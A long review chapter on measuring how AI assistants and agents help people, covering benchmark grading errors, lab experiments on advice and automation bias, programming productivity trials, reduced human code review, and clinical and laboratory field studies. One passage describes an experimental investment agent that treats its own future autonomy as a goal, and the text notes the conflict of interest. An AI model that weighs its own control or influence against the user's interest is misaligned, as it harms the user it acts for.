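Graders, like agents, make mistakes. The language model that grades VitaBench is right about 95% of the time. If its errors were independent, a perfect agent would receive eight passes in a row only 66% of the time, so even a small error rate can distort scores for repeated success. Wu and colleagues read all 315 failed runs in the tests on unsafe pressure and misconduct, and found that 19 had failed because of grading errors. They corrected these, but reading only the failures cannot reveal runs that passed by mistake.

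People are not always a better standard than models. Sturgeon and colleagues had 468 people grade 900 of the replies in HumanAgencyBench and measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha was only 0.32 between individual graders and the average of the others, but 0.58 between o3 and the human average. The people may have lacked the time or knowledge to judge well, but they may also have disagreed about what it means to respect a user's choices, which more accurate graders would not settle.

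The choice of scoring rule can matter more than any grading error. In Wu and colleagues' negotiations, the leading models found the best joint deal in only 14% of tests because they gave in to a pushy partner, but their deals were worth 95% of the maximum on average. Across all 18 models, deals were worth 93% of the maximum when the model gave in and 90% when it held firm. Giving in is therefore a serious weakness if the benchmark rewards firmness, but almost harmless if it counts points.

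A benchmark also contains only the dangers its designers thought of, and a harm that occurs once in 10,000 conversations will probably not appear in a few hundred tasks. Tang and colleagues avoided the problem of rare harms by starting from risky situations, but their results are therefore of little use for estimating how often such situations arise. A correct final state also does not guarantee a good outcome for the person. If Ms Ito has to leave an important meeting early to catch her noon flight, the database still matches the recorded answer and the agent passes.

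## Controlled experiments with people

Researchers need experiments with real people to learn whether users accept good advice, notice bad advice and understand work that an agent has done for them, because simulated users follow their instructions. Comparing people who have an agent with people who work without one shows whether the agent helps, while comparing two agents shows only which is better. To find out whether the person adds anything, researchers also need to know how the agent would do alone. Few experiments include all of these conditions.

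### Agents built to the theory

Fern and colleagues tested their goal-inferring assistant on 12 computer science graduate students, who played two games. One was the door-opening task from the researchers' simulations, in which the player crossed a grid of 49 squares, each with four doors, to fetch wood, food or gold. After each move, the assistant opened one door, and the player could walk through it or open another.

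The assistant saved 51% or 55% of the player's actions, depending on how it chose the doors. Opening doors at random would have saved 25%, and an assistant given the goal would have saved 78%. Even that assistant could not save every action, because the player always opened the first door herself.

In the other game, players prepared one of eight recipes. The assistant was allowed to fetch, mix and heat ingredients, but not pour them, because pouring was irreversible. A cautious version, which waited until one recipe was much more likely than the rest, saved 54% of actions. A bolder version saved 64%, probably because its wrong guesses were easy to correct.

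Nobody played either game without the assistant. The researchers calculated the savings against the shortest possible solution without help. Unaided players would sometimes have needed more actions than that, so the assistant may have saved more than reported. But the experiment counted only actions, not time or effort. A third test, on finding folders, used 810 recorded requests to open or save files and a simulated user who accepted every useful shortcut. The average number of clicks was 1.23 with the assistant, down from 1.37 with an existing prediction program.

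Opening the right door helps someone carry out a plan but does not improve the plan itself. Nakahashi and Yamada (2021), in *Balancing Performance and Human Autonomy with Implicit Guidance Agent*, studied agents that try to do both. They recruited 100 adults in Japan for an online maze game in which a player and an agent had to trap one of two moving targets from opposite sides. Neither could do this alone, and it was hard for people to see which target was the better choice. Each participant played five rounds with each of three agents:

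- a supportive agent, which worked out which target the player wanted and helped her catch it;
- an explicit guide, which showed her the best target;
- an implicit guide, which chose its own route so that she could tell which target it was heading for.

Players caught the best target significantly more often with either guide than with the supportive agent, and the two guides did about equally well. Players felt they had more initiative with the implicit guide than with the explicit one. The reported test statistics imply that the type of agent accounted for about 27% of the variation within players' ratings of their own initiative, a large effect.

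Players also found the explicit guide harder to work with, possibly because it put more information on the screen, so some of the difference may come from the display. The game had only two targets, which made the agent's movements easy to interpret. It is unclear whether players actually had more control with the implicit guide, since both guides led them to the target the agent had chosen, though the implicit one did so less obviously.

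### Good advice that people reject

Some correct advice looks wrong. *When Suboptimal Rules* (Elmalech, Sarne and colleagues, 2015) used a game in which the player makes a single offer for a company. She knows only that its value to its owner is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and that it would be worth x times as much under her management. The owner accepts any offer above what the company is worth to him.

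Suppose x is 1.6. It seems obvious that she should offer something, since the company is worth more to her than to the owner. But if he accepts an offer of 60, his value must lie between 0 and 60, which is 30 on average. The company is then worth 1.6 × 30 = 48 to her, and she has paid 60 for it. If O is her offer, the chance that he accepts is O/100, and her average profit is

profit = (O / 100) × (x × O/2 − O) = O² × (x − 2) / 200

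If x is below 2, every offer above 0 loses money on average, so the best offer is 0. If x is above 2, the best offer is 100.

The researchers recruited 300 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. Half played this game ten times each, with different values of x. The other half estimated the chance that two students in a class share a birthday, another problem whose correct answer surprises people. In each game, 50 people had no adviser, 50 had an adviser that gave the best answer, and 50 had one that moved its answer towards what people find natural. Participants earned a bonus for doing well.

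Without advice, 3% of offers for the company were optimal. With the optimal adviser, 35% of offers were within 10 of the best one when x was below 2, and 43% when x was above 2. With the compromise adviser, the figures were 40% and 64%. Elmalech and colleagues report that compromise advice also led to significantly better performance in the birthday game.

The formula shows why a compromise can work. At x = 1.6, the compromise adviser suggested an offer of about 11, which loses 0.23 on average. An offer of 60 loses 7.2, and 36% of the people without an adviser offered 60 or more. Someone who would have offered 60 without advice gains 7.2 by following the optimal advice and about 7.0 by following the compromise. The compromise is the better advice if, for example, she has a 63% chance of following it but only a 60% chance of following the optimal advice.

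This calculation assumes that advice has no effect unless people follow it. In the experiment, even people who rejected the optimal advice tended to avoid the worst offers. The two groups also made different offers on average when x was 1 or 3, although both advisers recommended the same offer in those cases. Each participant had the same adviser throughout, so strange advice in some rounds may have made people doubt sensible advice in others.

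An obvious objection to the compromise adviser is that it misleads people. In the birthday game, it tells them a probability that it has calculated to be wrong. A user who discovered this might reasonably stop listening to it, and a single session could not measure that effect. The researchers chose this method because earlier attempts to convince people of the best answer had little success, and because teaching people takes time and effort. In *Intelligent Advice Provisioning for Repeated Interaction*, Levy and Sarne (2016) later designed advisers for people who receive advice repeatedly. In tests with hundreds of participants, one method raised users' profits and another raised their satisfaction, and neither did worse than the alternatives on the other measure.

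### Judging an agent by its luck

When an agent acts for someone instead of advising her, she may see only the results. She may then blame the agent for bad luck and give it less to do. Altshuler and Sarne (2018), in *Modeling Assistant's Autonomy Constraints as a Means for Improving Autonomous Assistant-Agent Design*, measured this with an investment game.

Each of 679 participants started with 100 virtual dollars. In each of 20 rounds, they decided how much of their money to entrust to an agent, which invested all of it in one of eight stocks and charged a commission of 0.2%. They knew the possible returns of every stock and saw their profit or loss, but not which stock the agent had picked. One agent always picked the stock with the highest expected return. The other, which the researchers call adaptive, also predicted what share of their money users would entrust to it after each possible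 result, and gave equal weight to this share and the expected return. The researchers had trained it on 7,546 decisions by 495 other people, who had played with an agent that picked stocks at random.

| Average share of their money that users entrusted | Highest expected return | Adaptive agent |
|---|---|---|
| Market with steadier returns | 54% | 64% |
| Market with more variable returns | 41% | 77% |

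An investment with a lower average return can earn the user more if she puts more money into it. Suppose the best stock returns 5% on average and a safer one returns 3%. She earns about 2.1% on all her money if she entrusts 41% of it to an agent that picks the best stock, and about 2.3% if she entrusts 77% to an agent that picks the safer one. In the experiment, the adaptive agent began with safer stocks and moved to riskier ones with higher returns as the game went on, because later losses did less damage to the user's confidence.

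Users made significantly more money with the adaptive agent in both markets. In the steadier market, it closed at least 35% of the gap between what users earned with the other agent and the most they could have expected to earn. In the more variable market, it closed at least 41%. It had a much larger effect on satisfaction. The share of users who were satisfied or would use the agent again roughly doubled in the steadier market and at least tripled in the more variable one.

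Reducing an agent's funds after a loss may be rational, however, because users could not see what the agent had chosen and a loss was some evidence that it had chosen badly. Showing them the choice and the reason for it might have kept their confidence without lowering returns, but Altshuler and Sarne did not test this. They also did not compare the adaptive agent with a simple one that starts with safe stocks and takes more risk on a fixed schedule, so it is unclear how much the predictions about each user contributed.

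This design also has a conflict of interest. The adaptive agent treats its own future autonomy as a goal, and its commission grows with the money it controls. In this experiment its users gained too, but the researchers note that with more weight on autonomy, the agent would keep making mediocre, conservative choices.

### Relying too much on an aid

People can also follow an agent when they should not. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of checking other information, and it leads to two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the aid did not report it. In a commission error, a person follows the aid's wrong instruction even though other information contradicts it.

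Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published a well-known experiment on this in 1999, and Skitka describes the method in detail in *Automation*, a report for NASA. Eighty undergraduates used a simple flight simulator. They had to keep a symbol on a moving target, watch four gauges, and press a button whenever their aircraft passed a marker on a map or a gauge entered its red zone. Half had an aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The researchers told them that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and the map were always right.

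Of the 100 events, the aid handled 88 correctly, failed to report six, and gave a wrong instruction for another six.

| Average number of correct responses | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events that the aid handled correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 events that it failed to report | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 events for which its instruction was wrong | 2.1 | About 6 |
| All 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

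(In the third row, the last figure for the group without the aid is calculated by subtraction from the others.) Participants with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to report, while those without it missed 3% of the same events. Participants with the aid also followed about two thirds of its wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of these participants followed all six. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) treated the findings as a warning about modern cockpits.

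Yet the group with the aid did better overall. It gained about 11 correct responses where the aid was right and lost about 6 where the aid failed. The aid would do more harm than good if mistakes made when it failed were more than 1.8 times as harmful as ordinary mistakes. The same would be true if it failed in more than about 20% of events instead of 12%, assuming that people relied on it just as much. They would probably grow more careful, but the experiment does not show how much.

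Participants estimated that the aid reported about 81% of events, when it actually reported 94%, so overestimating its reliability does not explain these errors. They seem to have relied on it because checking took effort while they were busy with something else. Designers therefore cannot assume that users who consider an assistant unreliable are checking its work. The aid also did not make the work feel easier or improve participants' tracking of the target.

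The opposite error, under-reliance, is also common. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) use the term "algorithm aversion" for people's tendency to avoid algorithms even when these forecast better than humans. The rejected advice in the company game and the reduced funds in the investment game are related cases. One person can make both errors in the same day, since reliance is appropriate only in the cases where the agent is right.

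If reliable agents make people careless, less reliable agents might keep them alert. *"Good Enough" Agents* (Rodriguez, 2023) tested this idea in several experiments. In one, 104 people recruited online each worked with two software agents to catch a moving target in 20 rounds of 30 seconds. The agents' movements were disturbed about 10% of the time in half of the conditions and about 75% of the time in the other half.

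Teams with the less reliable agents caught the target more often, 3.87 times a round compared with 3.5. Nearly all the improvement came from one agent, which normally ran straight after the target. The disturbance meant to make it less reliable led it to cover more ground and cut off the target's escape. The people themselves caught the target about equally often in both conditions, so greater human alertness does not explain the improvement. Because the disturbance in effect made the agent a better player, the result is poor evidence about reliance. Participants' trust in the agents did not differ significantly between the conditions.

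The statistics also overstate how certain the difference is, because the test counted each of the 2,080 rounds as a separate data point, although each person contributed 20 of them. In two other experiments, with more than 500 participants each, Rodriguez studied programs that make recommendations. Explanations and extra control settings, which designers often add to increase trust, could lead to over-trust, while less reliable recommendations reduced over-trust. But deliberately making an assistant less reliable to keep its users attentive also deprives them of some correct advice.

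### Delegating a whole task to a language-model agent

In the flight simulator, a participant could check any instruction by looking at a gauge, but a language-model agent's output is often much harder to check. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) watched 20 professionals at a large technology company use such an agent, GitHub Copilot running Claude Sonnet 4.6. The participants included data scientists, designers, product managers and software engineers.

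Each participant had 30 minutes to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company. The instructions said that the data did not record who had left, so participants had to construct a substitute for this information and consider what the results could show. If someone gave the agent only the instructions, it usually made a serious mistake called label leakage. For example, it might define leavers as people whose meeting hours had fallen, then use meeting hours to predict who would leave. Such a model can be more than 90% accurate, but only because meeting hours were used to define leavers in the first place.

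Of the 15 participants who produced a trained model, 11 had this fault in their work. The researchers graded how complete and how valid each result was. They also asked participants what their model predicted, what information it used and whether it had a leakage problem.

| Average score | 7 participants who understood more | 11 participants who understood less |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness of the work | 30% | 76% |
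| Validity of the work | 62% | 51% |

The difference in completeness was statistically significant, but the difference in validity was not. Two designers handed in complete work but could not answer any of the questions about it. Participants with more data science experience scored 51% for understanding, compared with 22% for the others, but experience did not help those who left everything to the agent. Three of the eight experts scored zero. One of them had divided the work among three subagents and ran out of time before reviewing the result.

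People who trusted AI more at the start were much more confident in their results afterwards (a correlation of 0.68), but their work was no more complete or valid. Participants' stated willingness to delegate was only weakly related to how much they delegated. A survey of users would therefore have been a poor guide to the quality of their work and how they produced it.

All 20 participants had the agent, so the experiment cannot show whether they would have done better without it. The researchers also did not assign people to delegate more or less, so those who delegated a lot may have differed in other ways, such as how much they cared about the task. The company had given job applicants several days for the same task, so the short time limit probably sharpened the conflict between finishing and understanding. Ma and colleagues present their findings as hypotheses for larger studies.

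### When a person and an agent do better together

Complementarity means that a person and an agent together do better than either would alone. This is a stricter test than whether the agent helps the person. In the company game, the optimal adviser playing alone would have made the best offer every time. Its advice helped people, but adding a person could only make the results worse than the adviser's own.

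For complementarity, the two must make different mistakes, and the person must be able to tell whose answer is right. Suppose the agent alone is right in 85% of cases and the consultant alone in 75%:

- both are right in 65% of cases;
- only the agent is right in 20%;
- only the consultant is right in 10%;
- both are wrong in 5%.

Let r be the chance that she follows the agent when only the agent is right, and s the chance that she keeps to her own answer when only she is right. If she always gives an answer on which the two agree, and otherwise picks one of the two answers, together they are right with probability

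0.65 + 0.20r + 0.10s

If she makes the right choice in 60% of disagreements, so that r and s are both 0.6, the pair is right in 83% of cases, which is better than her 75% but worse than the agent's 85%. She has to choose correctly in more than two thirds of disagreements for the pair to beat the agent.

A better agent makes it harder for the consultant to improve on its decisions. Suppose the agent is right in 95% of cases, including 23% where only the agent is right, and only the consultant is right in another 3%. She then has to resolve more than 88% of their disagreements correctly, or she will wrongly overrule the agent more often than she corrects it. A better agent can therefore improve the pair's results and still remove the reason for having a person check every decision.

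*Learning to Advise Humans in High-Stakes Settings* (2022) summarises earlier experiments in similar terms. AI advice can improve a team's results when people weigh it well, but they often do not. Some also stop using advice when it takes too much effort to work out why it contradicts their own view. An assistant that often disagrees with people may lose its influence even if it is usually right.

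The flight simulator experiment gives an idea of how much of an aid's potential benefit people can leave unused. Someone who always followed the aid would have responded correctly to 88 of the 100 events. Participants without the aid got 83.7 right, and those with it got 88.7. The aided group's small lead over the aid alone could easily be due to chance. If participants had followed the aid when it was right and stayed as alert as the unaided group when it failed, they would have got nearly all the events right.

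A person and an agent complement each other more easily when they do different parts of a job. In the maze game, the player and the agent had to approach the target from opposite sides, so both were necessary. The consultant and her assistant may divide their work similarly, if the assistant searches for free hours and she judges which client can wait. Complementing each other is harder when the person checks finished work, because she needs an independent view of what the answer should be. If she has left all the thinking to the agent, she is unlikely to know when it is wrong. In the study by Ma and colleagues, none of the less experienced participants noticed the circular reasoning in their own models.

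### From the laboratory to real work

Hughes and Habli (2026) question whether findings from one type of human-AI team apply to another, even when researchers use the same name for both. In *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, they reviewed 54 experimental studies from 53 papers and classified the teams by features such as who leads, how information passes between members and how much each member depends on the others. The studies formed five main groups, and eight fitted none of the groups they found.

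In 34 papers, the team was one person and one AI system. Games were the most common application, with only 10 papers, and winning a game was the team's goal in 20. The AI advised people in 32 studies and managed them in only two. In 18 studies, the person's role included accepting or rejecting the AI's recommendation. These experiments are more relevant to an assistant that suggests a meeting time than to one that rearranges a week's appointments without asking.

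None of the studies involved negotiation, which the reviewers define as two sides in conflict trying to reach an agreement. The studies therefore offer no direct evidence about assistants that bargain for their users, as the consultant's assistant might with a client's over who has to travel. The review covers only papers published before April 2025 with the phrase "human-AI team" in their title or keywords, so it leaves out many experiments on advice and automation, and most work with recent language-model agents.

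Results are easier to measure in a game than in real work. In the company game, the researchers knew the best offer and could measure exactly how far each participant was from it, whereas nobody knows the best possible week for a real consultant. But a player has one goal, set by the rules, and can lose at most a small bonus. A consultant with a real client would have more reason to check the assistant's work and perhaps less time to do it.

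The experiments described here also lasted a few hours at most. In the investment game, people changed how much they delegated within 20 rounds, so their behaviour in the first hour may be a poor guide to the following months. A consultant might learn which of her assistant's suggestions to check, or she might stop checking after a long run without mistakes. She might also lose the practice she needs to judge its work. Measuring these changes requires trials in which people use an assistant in their own jobs.

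## Trials and measurements in real work

Researchers can judge an assistant in a real job by its activity, the quality of its decisions, or the final outcome. For an assistant that schedules a consultant's meetings, these might be the number of meetings arranged, an expert's opinion of the times chosen, and whether her clients renew their contracts. Activity is the easiest to count, but it can rise a lot while the outcome stays the same.

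Random assignment keeps differences in skill from distorting measurements of real work, as it does in the laboratory. But it requires some people to do their own jobs without an assistant, and many no longer want to.

### Programming with and without AI

METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran into this difficulty when it repeated a trial of AI programming tools. In the original trial, from February to June 2025, experienced developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own open-source projects. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each task, and the developers recorded how long each one took. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the developers believed it had made them faster.

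The second trial began in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. In the table, a minus sign means that tasks took less time with AI.

| Developers | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, original developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

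Both later intervals include zero, so the data are compatible with no speed-up. But METR calls the data an unreliable signal and thinks the true speed-up was probably larger. More developers than before declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting work that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it.

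A trial can understate how much time AI saves if developers choose which tasks to submit. For example, a developer has ten tasks that would each take the same time without AI. AI cuts the time by 5% on six of them and by 40% on the other four, an average of 19%. If she submits only the first six, the trial will measure a saving of 5%. Random assignment cannot correct this, because the tasks that benefit most never enter the trial.

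Agents also made it harder to measure how long a task took. Suppose a developer spends ten minutes instructing an agent, works on something else for forty, and then checks the result for ten. The task has taken an hour by the clock but only twenty minutes of her time. METR considers the recorded times unreliable for developers who ran several agents at once. It had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made more people decline to take part. One developer finished none of the tasks for which METR had ruled out AI.

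TFD (2026) reanalysed the public data in a forum post, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, and found an overall speed-up of 6%. The speed-up was 12% on tasks where developers had predicted that AI would save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. A rough correction for missing tasks and developers raised the overall figure to 20%. TFD deliberately made choices that favoured large speed-ups and did not calculate margins of error, so the 20% illustrates how much the missing data could matter and is not an estimate of the real effect.

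An employer can avoid some of these problems by randomly choosing which people get the assistant. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combines three such experiments at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company, with 4,867 developers in total. Developers with access to an assistant that suggested code as they typed completed 26% more tasks. The standard error was 10.3 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from about 6% to 46%. These tools did much less than current agents, which can write a whole program.

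The design of these trials supports a causal claim, at least for the tasks and people included. But the trials measured activity, either as time per task or as the number of tasks completed. Some developers in METR's study said that the quality of their code, or the amount of testing and documentation, differed depending on whether they could use AI, and a comparison of times misses those differences.

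### From written code to software that people use

After writing a change to a program, a developer usually submits it as a pull request, a proposal that colleagues can review before it is merged into the shared code. The company then has to test and release the new version, and users have to want it. A gain in writing speed can be lost at any of these later steps. If a team writes 20 changes a week and can review 24, doubling the writing to 40 raises the number of reviewed changes from 20 to 24, an increase of only 20%. The other 16 have to wait unless the team reviews less carefully or merges them without review.

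He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. They analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The monthly average per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, slightly more than double.

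Some of that increase might have happened without AI. To estimate AI's effect, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after she started using AI, then adjusted for changes in output over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. If her output rises by 30% while theirs rises by 15%, the estimated effect of AI is 1.30 / 1.15 = 1.13, or a 13% increase. On the researchers' preferred estimate, output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept growing with use, reaching 46% above its earlier level by April 2026.

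The developers chose when to start using the AI tools and how much to use them, so this comparison is weaker than a randomised trial. A developer who has a lot to write may use more AI for that reason. Estimates of the average effect of adoption ranged from 14% to 42% depending on the statistical method, and the lower estimates were not statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues regard the study as strong evidence that AI increased output, but not of the exact amount. The company also did not limit spending on AI tools, so its results are probably better than average. Monthly spending per developer on the main tool, Claude Code, rose from $42 to $856 in nine months.

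Developers don't appear to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. The gain was much larger in repositories started since 2022 (44%) than in older ones (12%, not statistically significant). This difference may partly explain why METR's first trial, on mature projects, found a slowdown.

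Each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to handle, because the total rose to 3.1 times its earlier level while the number of reviewers rose only to 1.5 times.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with written comments | About 39% | About 21% |
| An automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

If the shares and the totals refer to the same starting months, about nine times as many pull requests as before received no human review. The company therefore removed the review bottleneck largely by letting work skip human review. Quality did not obviously drop as a result. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But He and colleagues point out that these measures miss undiscovered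 defects, service failures and code that will be hard to maintain. The study measured activity and some early signs of quality, but it did not measure whether customers were better off.

Public projects also show less review of AI-assisted work, although the reasons are less clear. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organisations that work on AI. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for pull requests with a trace of AI, but the gap disappeared when the analysis weighted contributors differently. Among contributors whom the paper calls fleet operators, the review rate fell below 30%. Their rate had been only about 50% in early 2024, before agents came into use, so AI cannot explain all of the difference. *On Autopilot?* (2026)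 found that most open-source pull requests made jointly by people and AI closed without an explicit review. Changes from developers with little responsibility for the code got through faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members. Both studies are observational, so they cannot show that AI caused the lack of review.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tracked the output of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for sharing code, from commits (saved changes to code) to releases. They matched developers who adopted AI tools with similar ones and compared how their output changed. Commits rose by 40% with tools that complete lines of code, and the cumulative increase reached 140% with interactive agents and 180% with autonomous ones. But after that 180% increase in commits, the number of projects was up by only 50% and releases by 30%.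 Each release therefore took about twice as many commits as before (2.8 / 1.3 ≈ 2.2).

They attribute this to human bottlenecks and estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. This number measures how easily more of one can make up for a shortage of the other. At 0, people and AI are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. Economists often describe such cases with a formula which, at an elasticity of 0.25 and with equal weights for the two inputs, becomes

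output = (½ × A⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

Here A is the work done with AI and H is the human work, both relative to their earlier levels. If A rises to 2.8 and H stays at 1, output rises by only 24%. Even unlimited AI work would raise it by no more than 26%. If A rises to 2.8 and people also do 50% more at their own steps, output rises by 80%. The equal weights are only illustrative, but the example shows why a company with fast agents may gain more from improving its reviewing and testing than from buying faster agents.

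The gain shrank further when software reached its users. On four major app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found moderately more new apps but no increase in total usage. People have limited time for apps, so a new one may take users from another. Total usage is closer to a final outcome than commits or releases are, but it is an imperfect measure because a better app can save people time. Comparing adopters with similar developers makes a causal reading plausible for commits and releases. Such a reading is harder to justify for the marketplaces, where many other things affect how much people use apps.

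### Diagnosis, treatment and patients' health

Final outcomes are easier to measure in medicine, because clinics can ask patients whether they have recovered. Penda Health runs clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya, where most patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of medical training and a year's internship. Its assistant, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check an officer's notes as she writes them. A green mark means it has found no problem, and a yellow bell marks advice she can ignore. She has to acknowledge a red alert before she can continue, but she still makes every decision.

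Timing mattered, as it did with LookOut. Penda considered checking the notes only when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. But by then the officer had often explained the next steps to the patient and found it awkward to take them back. The final version checks each part of the notes as soon as the officer moves on to the next.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 57 officers who had the assistant with 49 who did not, across 15 clinics and nearly 40,000 visits. Penda had assigned the assistant at random within each clinic. For a sample of 5,666 visits, 108 doctors judged the notes without knowing which officers had the assistant.

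*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reported a larger trial of the system's effect on patients. The trial randomly assigned 103 officers at 16 Penda clinics and enrolled 9,691 patients. Its main measure was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, unplanned emergency care, a missed diagnosis and death. Independent doctors decided which cases counted as treatment failures.

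| | Korom and colleagues | Agweyu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 16% fewer errors with the assistant | Odds of a better rating 1.74 times as high |
| Treatment | 13% fewer errors with the assistant | Odds of a better rating 1.71 times as high |
| Patients | 3.8% not feeling better after eight days, against 4.3% without it | Treatment failed for 2.2%, against 2.0% without it |

Both studies found statistically significant differences in diagnosis and treatment, but not in patients' health. The percentages in the first study imply that diagnostic errors fell from about 35% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from about 57% to 49%. These are large improvements in decision quality. However, the doctors who judged the visits saw only the written notes, and an assistant that prompts officers to write fuller notes can improve the ratings more than the care. Doctors who judged the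 same visit also agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error.

In the first study, Penda also coached the officers who had the assistant, told them how often they left serious alerts unresolved, and praised those who used it well. Before this campaign, the reduction in treatment errors was only 4% and not statistically significant. At the start, 35% to 40% of these officers' visits ended with an unresolved red alert, about the same as in the comparison group, where the software recorded alerts without showing them. The share later fell to 20% among officers with the assistant and stayed at 40% among the others. Penda had also made the software faster, so coaching may not explain the whole change. The random assignment supports a causal claim about the assistant and the coaching together, but not about either alone. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

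Officers in the later trial got no extra incentives to follow the advice, and many did not. Experts reviewed 1,000 responses with red alerts and considered 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in only 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The experts considered the officer's choice unjustified in 72% of cases. Low acceptance, a main limit on the value of advice in the theory and laboratory experiments, therefore limited it in these clinics too.

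In the raw figures, treatment failed slightly more often with the assistant, but the two groups of patients were spread differently across clinics. One clinic supplied 23% of the patients seen with the assistant and 9% of the others. After adjusting for clinic and officer, Agweyu and colleagues estimated that the odds of failure were 23% lower with the assistant, with an interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. This is about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, and anything from 13 fewer to one more is plausible. The assistant is therefore unlikely to have a large benefit, though a small one is quite possible.

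Decisions can improve while outcomes barely change. The first study implies that about 72 fewer visits per 1,000 would involve a treatment error. Many illnesses in primary care get better whatever the treatment. If one in 20 of those errors would have led to a treatment failure, avoiding them would prevent 3.6 failures per 1,000 patients, which is well within the trial's range.

Detecting such a small difference takes a lot of patients. The researchers had planned for a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1%. A common rule of thumb for the number of patients needed in each group is

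n ≈ 16 × p × (1 − p) / d²

where p is the average failure rate and d the difference to detect. Patients of the same officer tend to have similar results, so the researchers increased the number by half. On this rule, detecting a fall from 2% to 1% takes about 7,000 patients in total, and detecting a fall from 2% to 1.5% takes about 33,000. For hospital admissions and deaths, which are rarer still, later calculations for the trial suggested that more than 100,000 would be necessary.

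A Nairobi clinical officer told Michigan Public (2026) that AI Consult had helped her catch an infant's heart defect that she would otherwise have missed. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis. Her account shows how the assistant can help, but she cannot know what she would have done without it, and one case cannot show how often this happens. The trial found no serious harm from the assistant, but it was too small to rule out rare harms.

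### Who decides and who corrects in an X-ray experiment

The clinical assistant advised one person on one patient at a time. In *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation*, Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues (2026) studied a closer collaboration, in which a scientist and several agents ran experiments at a synchrotron, a machine that produces intense X-rays. The team mapped how tiny particles arrange themselves in a film. After each measurement, the system had to choose where on the sample to measure next.

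The scientist gave instructions to a lead agent, which divided the work among specialist agents for operating the instrument, analysing the data, choosing the next position and drawing live charts. The agents ran on Claude Code. The researchers kept every message from three sessions, which totalled more than 50 hours of active work. Another agent then traced who had proposed each idea, who had decided on it, and who had made or corrected each error. The ranges below cover the three sessions.

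| | Scientist | Lead agent |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all ideas proposed | 20–21% | 49–57% |
| Share of decisions made | 31–38% | 53–58% |
| Share of decisions on ideas that someone else had proposed | 51–55% | 35–44% |
| Share of own ideas that led to a change in the code | 48–61% | 36–45% |

The lead agent made most of the decisions, but many of them concerned its own ideas. When an idea came from someone else, the scientist was more likely to decide on it. About half of all decisions drew on another participant's ideas or evidence. Counting messages or decisions would therefore be a poor measure of the influence of the scientist, who wrote less than 1% of the text, measured in tokens (the small pieces of text that language models process).

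The lead agent introduced 45% to 61% of the errors that the team corrected and caught 41% to 48% of them, including many of its own. The specialist agents introduced most of the rest. The scientist's mistakes were mainly slips, such as giving the wrong data folder or a value that was off by a factor of ten, and the agents caught these. In two sessions, 18% of all corrections began with the scientist noticing somebody else's error, and in the other session 8% did. The scientist made one of the repairs, and the agents made the others. Between 59% and 68% of corrections involved more than one participant.

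The scientist caught an error that the agents had missed. The agents had set the minimum distance between measurements to 0.01 mm, and the lead agent had confirmed the setting, but the scientist saw on the live chart that the measurements were still at least 0.05 mm apart. The setting had had no effect, and the agent responsible for choosing positions corrected the program. The agents tended to find faults by reading code and records, while the scientist often found them by checking whether the results made physical sense. Complementarity requires this kind of difference between a person's mistakes and an agent's.

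The system also seems to have saved time. Setting up a basic experiment of this type had previously taken about six hours and usually needed three experts, while one scientist with the agents needed about two hours. When the scientist asked for a change to how the experiment ran, the first measurement with that change came a median of 22 minutes later, compared with the few hours that changes had usually taken before. These are comparisons with past practice, and the researchers did not run the same experiment without agents or without a scientist.

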